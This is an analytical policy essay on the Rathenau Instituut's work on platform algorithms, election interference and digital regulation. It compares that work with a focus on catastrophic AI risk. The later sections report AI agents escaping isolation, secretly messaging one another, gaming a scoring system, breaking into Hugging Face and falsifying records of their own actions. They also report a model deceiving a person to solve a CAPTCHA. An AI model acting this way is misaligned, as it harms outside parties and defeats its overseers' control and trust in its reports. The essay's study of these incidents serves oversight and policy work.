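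The sessions led to two prototypes. One warns users when a post unexpectedly goes viral and helps them withdraw it, even from other platforms. The other shows the progress of a moderation decision and lets the user video-call a moderator. Both are meant to illustrate what is possible, and the second would be very expensive for a platform with millions of users. The study is more convincing about what this group needs than about whether a large platform could provide it.

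It also warns governments that measures limiting anonymity or access to information can hurt the people they are meant to protect. *Digitale inclusie* (2025), a message to parliament from the Rathenau Instituut, argues that government can set conditions for the design of online environments, including at European level.

### The election study

The House of Representatives asked the institute to investigate what recommendation algorithms contribute to foreign interference in elections. Ex and colleagues read academic, legal and journalistic sources, held a session with experts, and contacted the platforms. Snap gave an interview, and Meta and TikTok answered in writing. Google and Microsoft declined, and X and Telegram did not respond.

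Their main foreign example is Romania, where Călin Georgescu won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with no campaign budget and hardly any television exposure. Organisers had used Telegram to instruct thousands of people to post in his favour, and influencers promoted him without saying that their videos were political. Romania annulled the election, but it is hard to determine whether the campaign changed the result.

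In the Dutch example, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated more than 550 fake accounts on X around the 2025 election. The accounts posted over 23,000 times, mostly by sharing messages from outspoken Dutch users. At least 225 of them were run from Nigeria. They shared messages from Forum for Democracy and Geert Wilders most often, and from the Christian Democrats and the liberal VVD once each.

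This is strong evidence of organised deception. But Ex and colleagues define interference as the work of a foreign state or its representatives, and the only link to a state here is two experts' suspicion of Russia. Ex and colleagues acknowledge that some people run such accounts for money. A strict definition is still useful because a government that calls a campaign "interference" too easily could silence legitimate opponents.

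Without the platforms' internal data, outsiders could not establish:

- how many people saw the misleading posts, including those that platforms later removed
- where many of the accounts came from
- how platforms look for networks of fake accounts, and how many they miss
- which weights and other rules decided what users saw

The Rathenau Instituut had already told parliament in November, in *Verkiezingsdata onder democratische controle* (2025), that what happened online during the election was still largely unknown. The study therefore shows that interference is possible and that people attempt something like it, but not that it changed any votes. The cabinet concluded that the election was fair.

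The Rathenau Instituut also told parliament that, according to experts, platforms did not seem to take simple measures such as removing fake accounts. This criticism is too sweeping, since Meta says it removed 698 million fake accounts between July and September 2025. A better one is that nobody outside Meta can tell how many remained. TikTok removed 187,000 fake accounts before the Czech election, yet a pro-Russian network still drew at least 5 million views.

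Other failures are easier to verify. X reported that it had no Dutch-speaking moderators for its 8.2 million Dutch users, while TikTok had 100 for 6.7 million. Twelve days before the election, the interior ministry reported to X a post telling left-wing voters to choose two candidates, which would have made their votes invalid. X left the post online, while Meta removed the same message five days after the ministry reported it.

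### Ban the algorithms or change them

The Dutch coalition agreement of January 2026 promised to ban "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic algorithms". The Rathenau Instituut responded in June with *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* ("Don't ban, but adapt"), a position paper without a named author. It argues that a ban on polarising content would conflict with freedom of expression, which also protects speech that offends or shocks. Defamation and incitement to hatred are already illegal. A ban on polarising effects would require proof that a particular algorithm had caused them, which is very hard to obtain.

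The institute therefore prefers rules for design. Platforms could favour posts that people from opposing groups both value, add a check before a post goes viral, or give new accounts less reach just before an election. Each measure has drawbacks. For example, limiting the reach of new accounts would also affect honest users. In an experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues moved divisive posts down the feed, and users felt less hostile towards political opponents but spent five minutes less on the platform.

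The paper recommends that parliament press platforms on whether they have tested such changes and why they rejected them. It also recommends that platforms offer other algorithms and work with outside services, so that a newspaper or sports club could arrange a user's feed. This would give people more choice, but many may never use it. Ex and colleagues cite research in which young Dutch people said they made little effort to steer their feeds, so the default setting will probably matter more than the number of options.

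This paper can be reconciled with van Huijstee's openness in 2021 to banning some political deepfakes if such a ban covers only fabricated statements attributed to real people, not offensive opinions. Satire would still need an exception.

The paper goes beyond the evidence when it states that engagement-based algorithms recommend right-wing extremist statements more than average. The studies that Ex and colleagues discuss mostly concern right-wing politicians and media in general, and Huszár and colleagues looked at the mainstream right.

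The cabinet's letter of 1 June responds to the election study, not to this paper. The Dutch government agreed to ask platforms which changes they had considered. It is preparing a law and an organisation to detect foreign manipulation, and has continued a pilot that began with the municipal elections of March 2026. It also promised research into whether the alternative designs are feasible, desirable and legally possible, for use in the EU's 2027 evaluation of the Digital Services Act. The response is serious on detection but cautious on algorithms, where the Netherlands depends on agreement in Europe.

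### How strong is the evidence on polarisation?

The institute admits that researchers struggle to show that an algorithm changes people's opinions, and blames this on their lack of data. That explanation is reasonable, but it is not evidence of harm. When researchers got access to Facebook and Instagram for the 2020 experiment, Guess and colleagues found that three months of a chronological feed did not significantly change users' political polarisation. Milli and Piccardi did find effects on X, but these were on American users' feelings about opponents.

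Polarisation is only one reason for regulation. Voters have an interest in knowing whether a popular post comes from real supporters, even if the post changes nobody's mind. But the thin evidence counts against a permanent, detailed rule on how to rank posts, and supports the institute's suggestion to test changes and measure their effects first.

### When the government uses the algorithm

Public bodies can also violate rights with algorithms. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. One indicator in its risk model was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority judged this use of nationality discriminatory in 2020. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Van Huijstee's colleagues Hamer, Lemmens and Kool studied this kind of government profiling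 in *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022).

The scandal is also a reason for caution about detecting foreign interference. Ex and colleagues suggest that the government could report harmful election posts on its own initiative, whereas it now acts only on tips. They also propose an independent detection body and want safeguards against political influence and censorship. The independent body is safer, because ministers have an interest in how people talk about them during a campaign.

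### What the institute asks for, and whether it works

Van Huijstee has argued for some of the institute's requests herself, while others come from reports she co-wrote or from colleagues:

| Request | Her documented role |
| --- | --- |
| Legal duties in addition to voluntary codes | Argued in person, 2021 |
| Education in judging sources | Argued in person, 2021 |
| Access to platform data for researchers | Co-author, 2026 |
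| Supervisors with enough capacity | Co-author, 2026 |
| A parliament that questions platforms about design | Co-author, 2026 |
| A national dialogue with citizens | Colleagues' proposal, 2017 |

Legal duties have had some effect. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission has fined X for misleading users with its blue ticks and for restricting researchers' access to data. Users can also go to court, and in 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X should not have hidden an activist's posts without explaining why. Dutch News' *Beware the trolls, institute tells government as elections near* (2026) reports that when the institute presented the election study, it said existing law was not being fully used.

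But a law can also backfire. The EU's rules on political advertising were meant to help citizens recognise it. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, and Google deleted a seven-year archive that researchers had used. Experts fear that politicians will post more inflammatory messages to reach voters without ads, through the platforms' algorithms.

Data access has formally improved. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can request non-public data through the Authority for Consumers and Markets, the Dutch supervisor for the act. That was election day, too late for the campaign, so the coming elections will be a fairer test of this route. Experts told Ex and colleagues that platforms often reject requests and that researchers frequently do not know what data they could ask for.

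The AI Act leaves another gap, because it classes AI systems meant to influence voting as high-risk but does not prohibit them. Ex and colleagues want supervisors to have the capacity to clarify which systems fall under which category, and suggest exploring a temporary halt to the use of AI in election campaigns. Such a halt would be hard to define, since AI is used in translation tools as well as to make fake videos.

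Citizens' dialogues are now government policy, and the economics ministry is holding them online between 2026 and 2028 to discuss AI, norms and public space on the internet. The cabinet has not said how the results will bind it, so their influence on policy is uncertain.

The European Commission wants to simplify the rules. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed in 2025, would postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and let providers decide that their system is exempt without entering it in a public database. It would also define personal data more narrowly, so privacy law would no longer cover some data. Ex and colleagues accept that businesses need a lighter regulatory burden, but fear that supervisors would miss systems capable of influencing elections.

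Small companies have a good argument about the AI Act and privacy law, because these apply to them too and they have fewer lawyers. The argument is much weaker for the Digital Services Act, whose duties on election risks apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Registration in a database is also a small burden compared with what a supervisor loses without it.

The American government has another objection to the Digital Services Act, which it has called censorship. Ex and colleagues reply that national laws determine what people may say, while the act requires platforms to explain how they handle illegal posts and risks. They are right about the text of the act, but a platform that fears a fine may still remove lawful posts to be safe. This is one more reason to let independent researchers see what platforms remove.

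## How this approach compares with a focus on catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale because people misuse it or lose control of it. Researchers who put this risk first want to know what the most capable models can do and whether anyone can stop them. Van Huijstee has worked on other questions. Her staff profile, the Rathenau Instituut's *Dr. Mariëtte van Huijstee*, does not mention catastrophic risk, and web searches for her name turn up no statement by her on it. A comparison therefore has to rely on the reports she has signed and her institute's publications, and she may not agree with every inference from them.

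### The institute's position on existential risk

Five of her colleagues (Hamer, Kool, Hijstek, van Eeden and Das) discussed the subject in a 2023 study for the interior ministry, published in English as the Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI* (2024). They write that some experts see generative AI as a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that perform so many tasks so well that they can act very autonomously. Such systems might start pursuing, on a large scale, goals that their developers and users never intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Other experts consider this problem speculative and say it distracts from existing harms such as disinformation and bias.

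The five do not choose between these camps. They mention "worrying examples" of systems that deceived people to finish a task. In one case, a model claimed to have a visual impairment to persuade a person to solve the kind of visual puzzle websites use to keep out robots. They write that such cases explain why some people fear an existential risk. They also warn that people can use AI to write malware or get advice on weapons, because users often find ways around the safeguards.

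But their main conclusions are that generative AI makes known problems worse, adds new ones such as artists losing control of their work, and may overwhelm existing and planned policy. None of their five recommendations deals specifically with loss of control over AI. The institute thus treats existential risk as an open question and aims its advice at harms it can describe. The study also predates the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

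Van Huijstee wrote the 2026 note for the Jetten government with fourteen others. In it, the Rathenau Instituut advises ministers to temper hype about emerging technology and to monitor concrete applications and the concerns they raise. This is the closest thing to a view on speculative risks published under her name, but the chapter that gives this advice uses neurotechnology and quantum technology as its examples.

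### The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wrote in The New York Times that the AI systems of the time were far from an existential danger, but that nobody could be sure about those of one, two or five years later. De Groene Amsterdammer, a Dutch weekly, quoted him in an article on "rogue AI", meaning AI that has escaped human control. If the damage could be irreversible, governments cannot learn from it afterwards, so they have to find out what models can do before anyone gets hurt.

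According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, the British government founded the institute in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute's researchers have studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

Cyberattacks illustrate why they test models as well as products. AISI thinks hacking skills increasingly appear as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that trains a better office assistant may therefore unintentionally make it better at hacking, and a regulator who only asks what the product is for would miss this.

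AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete by itself, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and that newer models have since exceeded earlier projections. AISI runs its simulated attacks on networks without active defenders, so success does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

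In July 2026, however, AI agents attacked a real company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

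The apparent motive was mundane. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring system. The attack grew out of that effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack fell outside their tasks and joined anyway. Some also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale.

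This incident is strong evidence that a leading developer could not reliably keep its agents within the limits it had set, although it was not a catastrophe and happened in a test that asked the agents to hack. The mundane motive is not very reassuring either, because the alignment problem has never depended on malice, and an agent that strongly optimizes for a good score can also do damage. The problem remains in newer models. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (software that others install and trust) more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

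### Does the danger lie with the owner or the model?

Van Eeden and colleagues, including van Huijstee, call the position of big tech a problem of the whole system, partly because these companies can steer how billions of users behave through the design of their services. Someone who holds this view could explain the July attack by a company's conduct. OpenAI launched the agents, failed to isolate them and gave them tasks they could not complete, and another company bore the consequences. Van Huijstee studied a similar pattern in mining and manufacturing, where outsiders suffer from the risks a company takes.

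If a Dutch ministry had trained and run the same agents under the same conditions, they would probably have behaved the same way. The ministry might have been more careful beforehand or more open afterwards, but public ownership alone would not have kept the agents within their limits.

Conversely, even if a model always did exactly what its operator wanted, a school that could not work without it would still depend on the supplier, and a tax authority could still use it to pick out parents by nationality. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not require advanced AI.

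Neither danger can therefore be reduced to the other. Progress on one can make the other more important, because a perfectly obedient and very capable model gives its owner more power than an unreliable one. People who want to solve the control problem thus have good reason to care about who will control such models.

### Acting before the harm is documented

In *Opgave AI*, a report from the Dutch government's scientific council for policy (WRR), Prins, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) listed the idea that AI might turn against humanity among the extreme images that surround a new technology. They thought such exaggerated fears put people off AI and made them miss its benefits, and they wanted the government to be critical of anyone who sketched alarming scenarios. This was sensible advice at the time, and it still applies to confident predictions of extinction. But since July 2026 officials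 can no longer treat agents that act against their operator's wishes as a myth.

The Rathenau Instituut also sometimes calls for precautions before harm occurs. In the 2026 note, it urges organisations to replace their encryption now because quantum computers, though not yet powerful enough, could one day break much of it, with potentially enormous disruption. It cites the Dutch Court of Audit, which found that 71% of central government organisations had not started.

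The difference is probably that experts understand how a quantum computer would break encryption, and that new standards are available as a remedy. Loss of control over AI has no comparable remedy yet. AI-driven cyberattacks are closer to the quantum case, since researchers can measure how well AI carries them out and organisations can fix weak systems in advance. So by its own standard, the institute has good grounds to take such attacks seriously as a catastrophic risk, but weaker grounds to act on AI takeover scenarios.

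It is harder to decide how to divide attention between existential and smaller risks. *In de greep van AI* (2024), a report by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) for a police research programme, argues that existential worries are not wholly unfounded in the long term, but that they distract from the many smaller risks, which together could do more harm.

This judgement depends on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose everyday uses of AI seriously harm 100,000 people in the Netherlands each year, or a million in ten years. A catastrophe that harmed all 18 million inhabitants just as badly would weigh equally if it had about a 5.6% chance of happening in those ten years. If it were ten times as bad for each person, a 0.56% chance would be enough. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, so two people can agree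 on all the known facts and still set different priorities.

Whether one concern distracts from the other also depends on the measure taken. A specialist who tests models for hacking skills is not investigating discrimination at the same time, but a duty to report serious incidents, or a right for outsiders to inspect a system, helps address both concerns.

### Whether law and regulators can keep pace

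AISI's two estimates are that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every eight months or every 4.7 months. If a law takes two years to pass, models would be able to handle tasks eight times as long by the time it takes effect at the slower rate, and about 34 times as long at the faster one. The trend may not continue, but a law that names specific abilities could be out of date before it applies.

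People outside AI safety research share this worry. In his proposal *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Dutch member of parliament Dassen writes that AI develops far faster than democratic control, legislation and institutions can follow. He accuses parliament of an alarming lack of urgency.

In *Generative AI*, the Rathenau Instituut also points out that the AI Act borrows its method from product safety law, which works with measurable limits, such as those for smartphone radiation. Human rights are open norms, so it is hard to say when the risk of discrimination is low enough, or who should decide that. Tests for dangerous capabilities share part of this problem. AISI can measure a model's hacking skill, but legislators still have to decide what level is acceptable.

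The institute suggests that a permit system, in which a supervisor approves systems in advance, could strengthen the act. This would also suit people who worry about catastrophic misuse, since it puts the burden on the developer before the harm occurs. But the July attack shows a gap in any rule that applies only when a product enters the market. A market permit would have come too late, because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, partly with an internal model. Redwood Research attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved.

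Law can still work if it does not try to describe each new ability. Parliament can impose lasting duties to test models, secure the computers they run on, report incidents and admit inspectors, and can apply them during development. A technical regulator can then update the thresholds. This is more like the way governments supervise chemical plants than the way they approve household appliances.

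### Do open models spread power or danger?

The two approaches conflict most directly over open-weight models. A hospital that uses such a model benefits because the developer cannot switch it off. This is a drawback if the model has dangerous abilities, because the developer cannot recall it once people have copied it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

AISI found that the gap in cyber capability between open-weight models and the best closed models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. It based this on progress up to February 2026 and warned that open models might not replicate the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A delay of some months gives defenders time to repair weaknesses that the best closed models can already find, but it does not permanently prevent criminals from gaining the same ability.

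Much of the institute's plan for alternative suppliers avoids this conflict, because European email or document storage gives nobody a new weapon. The Rathenau Instituut's AI proposals are also modest. It points to GPT-NL, a public Dutch language model for which the economics ministry made €13.5 million available. The institute estimated in 2023 that training a model from scratch on the scale of big tech would quickly cost around $100 million. A model with GPT-NL's budget is unlikely to be nearly as capable as the most advanced ones, so it can serve ministries and universities without giving attackers much they do not already have.

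The conflict arises if Europe tries to build models as capable as the best ones and publish their weights. The sensible compromise is to have outsiders test such a model before release and to withhold the weights if its abilities exceed what defenders can handle. Europe would then be less independent in the most capable models, where it is already weakest.

Keeping models closed does not fully solve the problem either. Users also get around the safeguards of closed systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI. Openness also has safety benefits, because independent researchers can examine a model without its owner's permission. For models well below the frontier, these benefits probably outweigh the danger.

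### Parliaments, technical institutes or companies

Companies currently decide a great deal, including what outsiders may find out. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their experiments. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though they write that they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or earlier events. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

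The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. They admit that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would not face this dilemma, so the experience of these loss-of-control researchers is a good argument for the kind of supervision the Rathenau Instituut wants.

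Technical institutes such as AISI have more independence, but the problems they study can also arise in their own work. AISI has published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its cyber tests. In October 2026 it described how it had made its testing more secure and what work remained.

Citizens and parliaments have a different kind of knowledge, and they can judge how AI should be used in social life without understanding how a language model works. The Rathenau Instituut held conversations with about 230 people on social relationships and digital technology, including AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or therapist. Many feared that people would outsource part of their social life to machines. They wanted mental health apps and chatbots that imitate the dead to be tested, and to be used only under professional guidance.

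The same people could not determine whether a model can break into a hospital's network. It seems reasonable for technical institutes to measure what models can do and for parliament to decide how much risk is acceptable and who may stop a model. With catastrophic risks, however, publishing the details of a dangerous ability may help attackers. Parliament would need a confidential way to see the evidence, as it has for the intelligence services.

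### Common ground

Both approaches have reasons to distrust self-regulation, demand outside scrutiny and worry about concentrated power. Such power counts as a catastrophic risk if misuse includes misuse by an AI's owner, because a company or government with sole control of AI far more capable than anyone else's could do enormous harm even if its models obeyed every instruction.

The Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (2025), which advises the Dutch government on foreign policy, connects the two concerns but gives more weight to democracy. It notes that some experts call AI an existential danger, then discusses society's deep dependence on the technology. It also says that commercial AI companies put profit and power first and hardly consider the consequences for democracy and the rule of law.

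Marietje Schaake, a technology policy expert at Stanford University, comes closest to joining the two approaches. In Willemse's interview *AI bedreigt de democratie* (2023), she said she did not belong to the "alarmist school" and worried more about democracy. But serious people were making alarming claims, and it troubled her that nobody outside the companies could check them. She wanted worldwide oversight, and public data and computing power so that independent researchers could study large models. Researchers with this access could test claims about discrimination as well as claims about loss of control, so nobody would have to decide beforehand which fear is justified.
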